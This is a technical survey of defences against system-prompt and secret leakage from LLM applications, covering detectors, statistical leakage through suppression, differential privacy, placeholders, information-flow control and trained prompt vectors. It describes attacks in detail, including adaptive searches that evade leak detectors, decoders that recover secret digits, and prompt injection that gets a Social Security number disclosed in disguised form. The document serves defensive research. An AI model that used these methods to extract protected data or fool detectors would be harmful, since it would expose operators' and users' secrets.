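| Llama-3-1B | 17.3% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.7% | 11.4% | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-70B | 34.1% | 7.7% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-405B | 32.4% | 10.4% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 23.4% | 1.00 |

Llama-3-1B was a poor proxy because it failed to repeat even harmless messages, so the application blocked nearly everything. GPT-4 repeated the attacks faithfully as the proxy and then leaked the prompt as the assistant, so passing the repetition test does not prove that a message is safe. A good proxy has to copy accurately but be easy to manipulate, and the operator has to find one by experiment.

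An output filter in the same study allowed fewer exact leaks than Proxy Barrier on the three larger Llama models, with a rate of 3.8 percent on Llama-3-70B. On that model, Proxy Barrier allowed fewer near-complete copies, at 16.8 percent compared with the filter's 28.2 percent. The two defences check different things, so an operator could use both.

### Access and timing

The shop's choice depends first on what access it has to the model.

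| Detector | What the operator needs | When it acts | Can it detect text planted in a document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFT | The model's hidden states | After the model reads the input | Yes |
| LeakGauge | Probabilities for tokens in the input | After the model reads the input | Yes, with a gauge for that purpose |
| AdvGuard | The user's messages, in order | Before the model receives the message | No |
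| Proxy Barrier | A second model | Before the main model receives the message | Only if the proxy also receives the document |

A company that uses a model through a provider's API can usually run AdvGuard or Proxy Barrier but not CIFT. It can use LeakGauge only if the provider reports probabilities for the input, and it may have to retrain LeakGauge whenever it changes models. In tests, a trained LeakGauge network often worked well when moved to another model in the same family, but for some pairs of models it did little better than chance.

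AdvGuard added an average of 33 ms per message in its tests. Proxy Barrier can be much slower, because the proxy has to write out the whole message before the main model starts. Time and cost roughly double if both roles use the same large model, but a smaller proxy reduces them.

### Attackers who know the detector

Of these detectors, only LeakGauge has a published test in which the attacker had full access to both the model and the detector. The attacker ran an automated search for 20 tokens to add to each request. In some versions the attacker sought only to extract the prompt, and in others also to lower the detector's score. An attack succeeded if the reply contained at least half of the protected text.

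| Gauges in use | Gauges the attacker targeted | Attacks that leaked | Attacks that leaked undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.9% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 29.9% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 29.9% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 24.0% | 5.9% |

Attacks designed to evade the detector were less effective at extracting text, but a single gauge missed nearly all the successful ones. A second gauge that the attacker hadn't targeted caught almost all of them. An operator should therefore use several gauges and keep their wording secret. Zhang, Dong and colleagues caution that an attacker who can keep adapting might do better than in these tests.

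The evidence for the other detectors is weaker. Chauhan and Revankar assume that the attacker may know CIFT exists but doesn't know its trained weights, and they report no attack optimised against it. PLeak and LeakAgent adapted to AdvGuard's refusals, but neither was designed to break up its clusters. An attacker could do that by varying his questions more or spreading them over several accounts. Nayan and colleagues plausibly expect this to require more queries, but they did not measure how many. In the main tests of Proxy Barrier, Ribeiro and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who does know can look for messages that the proxy repeats and the main model follows.

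These detectors, like AREA, are unlikely to protect the friend's address, because the woman's question is ordinary. If the reply includes the address, only a check on that reply can stop it.

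## Secrets that can be inferred from ordinary answers

A gate cannot detect statistical leakage, because no reply states the secret. For example, a model may avoid a number because its instructions mark it as confidential, and someone who knows how the model usually answers may work out the number from replies that look harmless.

### The zero-information standard

An output reveals nothing about a secret if changing only the secret would leave the probability of every possible output the same. If *s* and *s*′ are any two values of the secret, *q* is the user's request and *r* is the reply, the condition is

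P(*r* | *s*, *q*) = P(*r* | *s*′, *q*) for every *r* and *q*.

The mutual information between the secret and the output is then zero, so a reader learns nothing about the secret from the reply.

Replies can reveal a secret without stating it. Suppose the secret is whether a person has a premium account, and both answers are equally likely. The assistant opens 60 percent of its replies with "Hello" if she has one and 40 percent if she doesn't. A gate that only blocks replies stating the secret would deliver them all. One reply carries only about 0.03 bits of information about the secret and lets an observer guess correctly 60 percent of the time. After 100 independent replies, counting the greetings would give the right answer about 98 percent of the time.

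The strict standard applies to all the replies the model might have written, so nobody can tell from a single reply whether a system meets it. It also covers everything else the recipient can observe, including whether the gate blocked something. A system can't meet it for secrets that its answers have to depend on, such as the shop's refund limit. The standard makes more sense for facts that the answer doesn't need, such as the friend's street when the woman only wants a delivery date.

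### Stories about a secret word

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested whether a secret affects a model's writing on an unrelated subject. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Guessing would be right half the time.

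The secret word never appeared in a story, but Llama 4 Maverick picked the right story 79 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 78 percent. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a large lens. In a harder test with up to 20 guesses and no list of candidates, Opus named the exact word in 14 of 30 trials.

A stricter instruction to avoid every theme connected with the word made most models write about something conspicuously different. Opus then picked the right story only 25 percent of the time, so an observer who knows this can reverse its choice and be right 75 percent of the time. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even for secrets such as "violin" and "copper". The one story whose secret was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room, so anyone who read the whole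 set could have identified it by the absence of a lighthouse.

Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models mostly told the same stock jokes whatever the secret was. Holtzman and West point out that their secrets were single words and that the other contents of a longer prompt might hide a secret's influence. A support assistant with a narrow task probably leaks less this way than a model that writes stories.

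### Recovering numbers from harmless answers

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, studied secrets with exact values. They describe the attack as a game:

1. A challenger draws a secret at random and puts it in the model's context.
2. The adversary chooses a number of requests from an allowed set and reads the model's replies.
3. The adversary guesses a property of the secret, such as whether a certain memory is present, and wins if the guess is right.

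For numbers, the team had the adversary guess each digit, with a 10 percent chance of getting one right by luck.

The adversary prepares by sending the same public model requests that contain secrets it chose. It uses the replies to train a decoder, a small language model that predicts the secret from harmless answers. The shop wouldn't see this preparation, because it doesn't involve the shop's application.

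The adversary must know which model the application uses, how long the secret is and roughly what kind of context surrounds it. The context must also identify the value as confidential. The adversary doesn't need the exact system prompt or the model's token probabilities.

The team tested eight proprietary models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Together, they refused all 160 direct requests for the secret, but the decoders then recovered it from answers to ordinary requests.

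| Digits in the secret | Chance of guessing the whole secret | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% on six of the eight models |
| 2 | 1% | 100% on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 | 0.01% | 82% on Claude Opus 4.6, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 41% of individual digits on Gemini 3.1 Pro |

These are the best results across many kinds of request and several decoders, so a typical attempt would do worse. The two-digit test also used secrets that were in the decoder's training data. This is realistic because an attacker can train on all 100 possibilities, but the four-digit result is better evidence that a decoder can recover a secret that was not in its training data. The 82 percent came from an attack that adapted each request to the digits already recovered. Fixed requests recovered 44 percent on Opus. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, adapting the requests lowered the rate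 from 44 to 23 percent.

GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast were much more resistant. Fairoze and colleagues report that neither leaked above chance for secrets of four digits or more. This overstates Grok 4.1 Fast's resistance, because in their results for eight-digit secrets, the decoder got the first digit right more than 30 percent of the time.

Requests for random numbers of the same length as the secret leaked the most, while creative writing and longer conversations leaked almost nothing. The shop's customers rarely ask for random numbers, so the assistant could refuse such requests without affecting many of them.

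That would reduce the risk but might not remove it. In another test, the team used 178 requests from real users and a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them. A decoder still recovered the secret from the meaning of the remaining text 61 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 79 percent on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On GPT-5.4, a decoder that used only the length of the reply was right 41 percent of the time. The test had only 80 cases for each model, but decoders trained on shuffled secrets scored no better than chance. A string search could not have stopped this leakage, since the text contained no digits to match.

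Preparing the full two-digit attack cost about $7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $134 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the adaptive four-digit attack on Opus cost about $5,000. An attacker pays this once and can then use the decoder against other applications built on the same model.

### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that much of this leakage comes from suppression, in which a model avoids the value it has to protect. Suppose the secret is the digit 7, and the model writes random digits by drawing evenly from the other nine. After *n* digits, the expected number of those nine that have not yet appeared is

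9 × (8/9)^*n*.

After 40 digits, this is about 0.08. Every digit except 7 has probably appeared, so its absence gives it away.

Real models avoid the secret less completely. The team measures suppression as 1 − P(secret)/10^−*N*, where P(secret) is the share of the model's *N*-digit numbers that equal the secret. A score of 1 means the secret never appears, and 0 means it appears as often as it would if the numbers were drawn uniformly at random. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63, so it wrote the secret at 37 percent of the random rate.

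At that rate, absence alone can't explain the perfect two-digit results. If Opus otherwise drew evenly, 200 two-digit numbers would miss about 13 of the other 99 values by chance, and the secret would appear about half the time. The decoder must also use other patterns. For example, if a model normally favours 47, the absence of 47 is much more informative than the absence of a number it rarely picks.

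When the context contained several numbers but the confidentiality instruction covered only one, the decoder recovered that number and did no better than chance on the others. Since all the numbers were equally present, this is good evidence that the instruction matters.

Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also tended to leak more (rank correlation 0.95), but this mostly reflects the difference between leaky and resistant models. Among the three models the team classed as leaky for this comparison, the correlation was 0.50, which is almost uninformative because a rank correlation of three items can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Opus suppressed slightly less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more.

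The team also varied the wording of the confidentiality instruction. The table shows the share of digits the decoder recovered from a two-digit secret; random guessing would recover 10 percent.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Standard instruction | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| One short request for privacy | 5% | 17% | 69% |
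| Note in a user's memory file | 4% | 8% | 66% |

On Opus and GPT-5.4, more emphatic instructions made the secret easier to recover. Gemini avoided the secret almost completely and leaked about the same amount under every wording.

The low figures may understate the leakage, because the team trained each decoder on the standard instruction and never retrained it. A decoder trained on the short request might recover more. The test also used only ten secrets for each model. Still, suppression on Opus was strongest under the most emphatic instruction, which fits the explanation. Operators who strengthen a warning to prevent direct disclosure may therefore increase statistical leakage.

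Suppression may also have causes other than obedience to instructions. In OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model whose training stages are public, the decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits before instruction training to 1.37 bits after the last stage. With no leakage, the uncertainty would be 6.64 bits, so the model already leaked a good deal before instruction training.

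### A gate can cause the same absence

A gate that deletes every occurrence of a short secret can create a pattern of suppression in the output even if the model doesn't suppress the secret itself. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since none of these studies tested such a gate. If the model draws evenly from all ten digits and the gate removes every 7, the reader sees an even draw from the other nine. After 40 visible digits, the expected number of missing digits other than 7 is again about 0.08.

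Replacing the whole reply has a similar effect. If the gate requests a new draft whenever it finds the secret number, the reader sees that number only when the second draft also happens to contain it. Checking the second draft too would remove the number altogether.

The risk falls quickly as the secret gets longer. To reach the same expected count of 0.08, the reader would need about 700 random numbers for a two-digit secret and about 117,000 random codes for the four digits of RF-7291. The shop's assistant would never print that many codes, so the gate can delete RF-7291 without this risk. For a PIN of one or two digits or a limit of £80, the gate should look for sentences that disclose the value and leave chance occurrences alone.

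### Memories and a Social Security number

The decoders can also detect personal information in ordinary writing. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 memories about one invented user and asked it to do routine tasks, such as writing an email. They trained a decoder to tell from the result whether a particular memory had been in the context. For comparison, they also had a language model judge check the text for memories it repeated.

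The team scored the decoder and the judge by advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The decoder scored 0.319 and the judge 0.058. In one case, an email about productivity at work never mentioned that the user had read two books about adoption. The decoder detected that memory, but the judge did not.

An advantage of 0.319 is clearly better than chance but doesn't allow confident conclusions about any single memory. The decoder flagged 64 percent of the memories that were present and about 32 percent of those that were absent. If half the memories were present, one flag in three would be wrong. At the judge's lower false positive rate of 2.4 percent, the decoder found 14 percent of the memories and the judge found 8 percent. Unlike the judge, the decoder had trained on this user's tasks.

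In a different experiment, the team used prompt injection to try to get a nine-digit Social Security number from a personal assistant's memory file. The model disclosed the number in a disguised form, so this is closer to transformed disclosure than to leakage from ordinary answers. The team ran 70 trials on each model, with up to 256,000 tokens of context.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
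|---|---|---|
| First digit recovered | 68 of 70 | 62 of 70 |
| Whole number recovered | 52 of 70 | 29 of 70 |
| Raw number written somewhere in the text | 69 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

Claude usually wrote out the number while reasoning about the request. An exact search for it could have caught 69 of Claude's 70 trials, but only if the gate covered the reasoning. The same search would have missed every successful attack on Gemini. Neither model disclosed the number when the researchers asked for it directly.

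### Differential privacy

Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a defence would have to make the model's output distribution nearly independent of the protected value. Differential privacy is a mathematical way to state how near. A randomised system *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two contexts *C* and *C*′ that differ only in the protected part, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

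Pr[*M*(*C*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*M*(*C*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, this is the zero-information standard. A larger ε lets the secret influence the output more, and a nonzero δ allows a small probability that the limit fails.

If a secret has two equally likely values and δ is zero, an observer's confidence in the right one can rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That is about 52 percent for ε = 0.1, 73 percent for ε = 1 and 98 percent for ε = 4. The ε values add up over a conversation, so ten replies with ε = 0.1 each allow a total ε of 1.

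An operator with access to token probabilities can estimate a secret's influence directly. *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) compares a token's log-probability with and without a piece of context. If the friend's address raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, its log-probability rises by log 3, or about 1.1. The system then can't satisfy differential privacy with ε below 1.1 unless δ is large enough to compensate.

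Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, limit this influence while the model writes. For a single piece of protected text, the method works as follows:

1. The operator labels the protected tokens, such as the friend's address.
2. The model calculates its next-token probabilities with placeholders in place of those tokens, which gives *p*_pub.
3. It repeats the calculation with the real tokens, which gives *p*_priv.
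4. The software mixes the two as λ*p*_priv + (1 − λ)*p*_pub. It chooses the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of *p*_pub.
5. It draws the next token from the mixture and repeats the process.

If the street name has a probability of 95 percent with the address and 0.1 percent without it, λ = 0.01 reduces the 95 percent to about 1 percent. The model can still write a normal reply, because most other words don't depend on the street. With λ = 0, the address has no influence.

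The method requires access to the model's token probabilities and one extra calculation for each group of protected tokens, though these calculations can run in parallel. Thareja and colleagues developed it mainly for rewriting private documents so that readers get the content without the personal details.

Later processing can't weaken differential privacy, provided that it has no other access to the original secret. *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard rule for a different problem, protecting a user's text from the company that runs the model. An output gate placed after a differentially private system does have such access if it searches for the secret, so the rule doesn't cover it. The gate's decision to block or deliver could reveal information that the model's reply did not.

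### Testing a privacy claim with canaries

A proof of differential privacy may not apply to the actual software if the developer has made a mistake. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, use canaries to test such claims. They examined systems that put private examples in the prompt to show a model how to do a task. The test works as follows:

1. A random draw decides, with equal chances, whether to replace one private example with a canary.
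2. The auditor sends a request designed to make the output differ if the canary is present.
3. The auditor guesses from the output whether it was there.
4. After many runs, the auditor calculates the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR).

Unlike a search for a session canary, this test looks for any effect of the canary, even if its text never appears. With δ at zero, the two rates give a lower limit on the real ε:

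ε ≥ max{ log(TPR/FPR), log((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)) }.

If the auditor detects 50 percent of the canaries with a false positive rate of 10 percent, ε must be at least log 5, or about 1.6. This would contradict a developer's claim that ε = 1, as long as the auditor did enough runs to rule out luck, because both rates are estimates.

The study tested two privacy methods on three large models and four datasets. One method, Report Noisy Max, splits 20 private examples into ten groups and asks the model the same question with each group. It counts the ten answers, adds random noise to the counts and returns the answer with the highest noisy count. A canary can affect only one of the ten votes, and the noise makes that vote hard to detect. The other method applies a similar idea to written text by averaging embeddings.

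| Claimed ε | ε measured by the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54–0.87 |
| 2 | 0.91–1.23 |
| 4 | 1.41–1.72 |
| 8 | 1.95–2.16 |
| No limit | 2.18–2.81 |

None of the measurements exceeded the claimed limit, but they rose with it, which suggests that the test detects real differences in privacy. The gap between the measurements and the limit grew at higher values, but this doesn't prove that the systems are safer than their developers claim. An auditor who fixes the false positive rate at 10 percent, as in these tests, could demonstrate ε = 8 only by detecting all but about 3 in 10,000 canaries. Choi and colleagues attribute the gap to splitting into groups, since the test gave a tight result when they used only one group.

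They also tested an output gate in which GPT-5 read each reply and withheld any that disclosed the private examples. The gate stopped a prompt injection attack that asked for all the examples, but not the auditor's request, which only made the model choose between two harmless labels. The auditor could still tell almost every time whether the canary had been in the context. This is a worst case because the auditor knew the canary's exact text in advance, but a customer who wants to confirm a guess about someone else's record is in a similar position.

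The audit covered single requests and measured the noisy counts or embeddings before the system turned them into a final answer. An outsider who saw only the final answer to one request would learn no more than the auditor did, and probably less.

### What the guarantee would cover

Differential privacy would limit what any reply could reveal about the friend's address, whether through a paraphrase, an unfamiliar code or a pattern nobody had thought to check. The limit would hold however an attacker worded the request. This is a much stronger guarantee than an output gate can give.

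The guarantee would cover only the text that the operator had labelled. If the shop labelled the street but not a delivery note about the house beside the old mill, the assistant could repeat the note freely. The guarantee also doesn't account for what a reader already knows or can learn elsewhere, and its limit weakens with each further reply.

Privacy methods can also make answers less useful. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, both methods gave worse results than an unprotected system even with no limit on ε, because splitting and combining the examples lost information. Such methods work best when an answer draws on many records and no single one matters much. The answer to the woman's question depends on one order record, so hiding the whole record would also hide her delivery date. The shop would have to leave the date unprotected and label only the address. RF-7291 is a harder case,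 because a system that made the assistant's replies independent of the code could never give it to a customer whose parcel was lost.

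## Keeping secrets out of the model's input

The shop doesn't have to give its model the refund code, RF-7291, because a server can issue refunds at the model's request without showing the model the code. A model can't reveal a secret it has never received, however an attacker words the request. Giving a model only the information its task needs is called data minimisation.

### A refund by order number

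With the code on the server, a refund could work like this:

1. A logged-in customer writes that her parcel never arrived.
2. The model calls a refund tool and gives it the order number.
3. The server takes the customer's identity from her login.
4. Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to her account, that the courier has recorded the parcel as lost, and that nobody has refunded it already.
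5. If everything is in order, the server returns the money to the card that paid and tells the model that the refund has gone through.

The customer's identity has to come from the login because an attacker could get the model to name another customer. The attacker can still get the model to request a refund they aren't owed, but the server will reject the request.

| Secret | Where it is now | What can still leak |
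|---|---|---|
| RF-7291 | On the server only | Nothing through the model |
| The £80 limit | In the server's code | The limit, to someone who watches which requests succeed |
| The friend's address, when the woman asks for a delivery date | On the server, which returns only the date and town | The date and town |
| The friend's address, when the friend asks if she gave the right flat number | In the model's input | The whole address, in any form |

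Keeping RF-7291 out of the model's input meets the zero-information standard, since the model's replies can't depend on a code it never sees. The last row is harder because the friend is allowed to see her own address, but text planted by a seller could get the model to send it to the seller.

The same change would have protected the travel planner whose Amap key leaked. The application could have added the key to each mapping request after the model wrote the request. But moving the code to the server achieves little if the assistant has a tool that can read the server's files. Yang and colleagues cite a reported weakness in Windsurf, a coding agent, that let attackers misuse a poorly protected tool to take configuration files, which often hold keys.

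### Placeholders

Sometimes the model has to refer to a value without needing to read it. If the friend wants a replacement sent to the same address, the model only has to pass the address to the courier. The application can give it a placeholder instead:

1. Before the text reaches the model, software replaces the address with a label such as ADDRESS_1.
2. It stores the label and the address in a table for that session, outside the model's input and the ordinary logs.
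3. The model writes a courier request that contains ADDRESS_1.
4. The software checks that the courier may have the address and puts it back just before sending the request.
5. It deletes the table when the session ends.

In the preprint *BodhiPromptShield*, which has not been peer reviewed, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) tested a system of this kind. It can replace a sensitive value with a label showing its type, a random token, or a vaguer description such as "a residential address in a major city". The descriptions did little to hide identifiers, which still appeared in an agent's final action 12.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.7 percent without protection.

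Each session has its own table to limit the damage from a theft. In an analysis of the design, an attacker who saw only the tokens recovered nothing. An attacker who stole one session's table recovered every value in that session but none from others, and one who stole the master secret recovered the values from every session.

Software has to find sensitive values before it can replace them. The table below shows the share of identifiers that remained exposed after replacement in 300 documents and in 493 records of agents at work. Presidio is Microsoft's tool for removing personal data, and the Casper-style method replaces values with realistic fakes.

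| Method | Exposed, documents | Exposed, agent records | Harmless text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 52.2% | 8.9% | 97% / 93% |
| Casper-style | 46.7% | 1.4% | 95% / 91% |
| BodhiPromptShield, default detector | 56.3% | 11.2% | 70% / 60% |
| BodhiPromptShield, trained detector | 7.4% | 1.8% | 80% / 75% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to replacing values early, before the agent copies them. But the detector matters a great deal too. Their default and trained detectors both act at that point, yet one left more than seven times as many identifiers exposed in the documents as the other. The trained one also removed a fifth to a quarter of the harmless text.

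The shop can avoid most of this problem because its database already records which field is the address. It needs a detector only for free text, such as a delivery note or a customer's message. An attacker can try to fool that detector by altering the text. Spelling out digits made the trained detector miss 28 percent of the values it had previously caught, and inserting invisible characters made the default detector miss nearly all of them.

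### What placeholders leave exposed

Placeholders hide a person's name but not what the text says about them. In 200 agent tasks, placeholders reduced the share of identifiers in the final action from 13.7 percent to about 3 percent. The share of tasks in which a judge model found a leaked secret fell less, from 38 to 29 percent with the trained detector, and that drop was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With a larger agent, the drop was 18.5 points and significant.

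Ma and colleagues also had a person judge whether the altered text still revealed particular facts. The share revealed fell from 100 percent without protection to between 24 and 53 percent, depending on the method. Each method was tested on only 17 facts, and the person was a co-author, although an independent reader mostly agreed with the judgments. A judge model given the same task agreed with the person barely more often than chance, so an operator shouldn't rely on such a model alone to test its placeholders.

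The timing of restoration also affects how much leaks. When the software restored values while the agent was still planning, 51 percent of them were readable in the text it gave the agent. When it waited until the final authorised step, 1.6 percent were. On a scale from 0 to 3, helpfulness was 2.26 with late restoration and 2.15 with early. That difference is small enough to be chance, so there is no sign that waiting makes the agent less helpful. Ma and colleagues report the 0.11-point difference the other way round, as a loss of helpfulness from waiting.

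Restoring a value late doesn't ensure that the right person receives it. After the last step, 11.6 percent of identifiers appeared in the final action, close to the 13.7 percent without protection, because the software had put them back. For example, if the seller's planted text gets the assistant to email him ADDRESS_1, and the software restores placeholders in every email, he receives the friend's address.

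Ma and colleagues tested this danger on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Each of their 74 test cases paired a task with an attack that tried to send the user's data to an attacker.

| Restoration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No placeholders | 74.3% |
| For any recipient | 68.9% |
| Only for recipients named in the user's own message | 63.5% |

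These differences are small enough to be chance, so placeholders didn't reliably stop the agent from obeying the attacker, but they did affect what he received. In the banking tasks with protected values, the real value reached a tool call in at most 8.3 percent of cases, while legitimate restoration worked in at least 85 percent. The shop should restore the address only in requests to the courier and in replies to the friend's own account.

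### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control applies this kind of decision to all the data an agent uses. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and the integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source.

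When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result can go only to people who may read both:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If the friend, the shop and the courier may read the address, and the friend, the shop and the woman may read a gift message, only the friend and the shop may read a text based on both. That text is also untrusted if either the address or the message is. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its input a model used, so its output gets the combined label of all its input.

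Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against the operator's rules. Costa and colleagues give two basic ones:

- The agent may take an action with real consequences only if everything that led to the call is trusted.
- The agent may send data only to recipients whom the label lists as readers.

Either rule would stop the seller from getting the address. His returns page is untrusted, so an agent that has read it can't send emails, and he isn't on the address's list of readers. Encoding the address doesn't help him, because neither rule depends on the wording.

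FIDES does not check replies to the user by default. It treats the user as trusted and the system prompt as public. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on FIDES, also assumes a trusted user. The shop can't assume its customers are trusted, because a customer may be the attacker or the wrong person to see an address. It would have to label its instructions as secret and check replies too, which FIDES allows.

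### What strict rules block

Checking replies this way would block many harmless ones. Once the model has read the friend's order record, everything it writes gets the record's label. The woman isn't allowed to read the record, so the application would withhold even "Your parcel arrives on Friday".

FIDES reduces this problem by keeping restricted data in variables, which work much like placeholders. The main model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool. To get information about the contents, it can query a second model that has no tools and may have to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The answer's label records this form, so the operator can allow a single yes or no about the record while still blocking free text. A planted instruction could make the second model give the wrong answer, but a yes or no cannot contain a street name.

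On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without rules. With the rules on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged. The next table shows the share of tasks that agents built on GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules | FIDES, rules |
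|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With GPT-4o, the average score fell from 84 percent for the unprotected agent to 50 percent for FIDES, which doesn't fit Costa and colleagues' description of the loss of usefulness as modest. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. Switching to o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

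Other losses are the intended effect of the rules. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. The file is untrusted, so the rules block the payment. The shop would have the same difficulty if a customer forwarded an email from the courier and asked the assistant to follow the instructions in it.

The perfect security result also depended on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come through a field they had wrongly trusted. A real operator has to label its data without knowing which fields an attacker will use.

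Even with accurate labels, FIDES controls only direct flows of data. If the assistant contacts the courier only about expensive orders, the courier can learn something about the price by receiving a request. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such indirect flows because doing so would leave the agent hardly able to use any public tool after reading private data. Their guarantee also doesn't cover timing.

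Microsoft (2026) includes FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature, and its Microsoft Learn documentation lists public, private and user-identity confidentiality labels.

A label rule and an output gate make different mistakes:

| Case | Output gate that compares text | Label rule that covers replies |
|---|---|---|
| The address in an unfamiliar code | Probably delivers it | Blocks it |
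| A harmless reply from a model that has read the address | Usually delivers it | Blocks it, unless the operator makes an exception |
| A secret the operator forgot to mark | Delivers it | Delivers it |
| The woman repeats an address she already knows | May block it | Allows it, if the model hasn't read the record |

The rule is much stronger against disguised secrets because it only checks where the data came from, while the gate has to detect a secret in whatever form the model gives it. The gate is more practical when the model has to read private data and then talk to someone who is allowed to see only part of it.

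### Instructions without words

The application can't move all of the assistant's instructions to a server, because the model has to follow them. But it can replace their text with trained vectors that have a similar effect. The methods here remove the readable prompt, whereas AREA keeps it and adds such vectors.

Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyPrompt*, train the vectors *v* to minimise

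(1/*N*) Σᵢ L(*R*ᵢ | *v*, *Q*ᵢ) + L(*D* | *v*, *P*′, *Q*′).

L is the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability. The first part trains the vectors so that the model answers *N* ordinary questions *Q*ᵢ with the same replies *R*ᵢ that it gave with its original prompt.

The second part deals with extraction. *Q*′ is a simple request for the instructions, and *D* is the decoy the model should print in response, "Stop stealing the prompts!" During training, the researchers add a line *P*′ that tells the model to reveal its instructions when asked. Without this line, the model might refuse, and the training would not affect what the model prints when it complies.

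The team tested 88 system prompts on each of three models (264 combinations) with 193 extraction requests. It counted a prompt as leaked if the extracted text conveyed the meaning of even one of the prompt's sentences.

| Defence | Prompts protected |
|---|---|
| Filter for shared five-word runs | 42.8% |
| Trained vectors, first part of the formula only | 81.1% |
| ProxyPrompt | 94.7% |

All 14 prompts that leaked came from classification tasks, and the extracted text revealed each prompt's general purpose but not its detailed instructions. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed between 93 and 101 percent of the original. On maths problems, however, Llama-3.1-8B kept only 5 percent of its original accuracy with the filter, probably because correct answers shared phrases with the worked examples in the prompt.

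An attacker who gets past ProxyPrompt usually receives the decoy or other text that works poorly as a prompt. The vectors provide part of this protection because they don't correspond closely to any words. Their average similarity to the nearest token was 0.11 to 0.12, compared with 1 for ordinary text, so they lose much of their effect when the model puts them into words.

PromptObfuscation, from *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024), also trains vectors to reproduce the original replies, but Zhuang and colleagues note that it lacks the second part of the formula. In one of the paper's examples, an extraction request retrieved an ordinary prompt in full, but the obfuscated version produced only a short, in-character reply without the critical instructions. Yang and colleagues put SysVec (System Vectors) in the same class of defences. Both methods leaked very little on LeakBench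 but made answers much less useful. ProxyPrompt was not included in that comparison, so its good results on ordinary tasks may not carry over to LeakBench's more open-ended questions.

The shop can use ProxyPrompt only if it has access to the model's weights or the model's provider offers the training as a service. The shop would also have to leave the friend's order record as readable text, because the record changes with every session. The vectors also can't hide anything the model has to print, such as a refund code that it gives to customers.

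The vectors also don't stop a rival from copying the assistant's behaviour. A rival can find out what kinds of question the prompt was written for by using the assistant as a customer, although Zhuang and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know this. He can then collect questions and replies, the only data required for the first part of the formula. In the team's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, training started from random tokens and gave good results with as few as five questions. A rival with the same model could therefore train his own vectors without seeing the prompt, and a limit on questions per customer would hardly slow him down.
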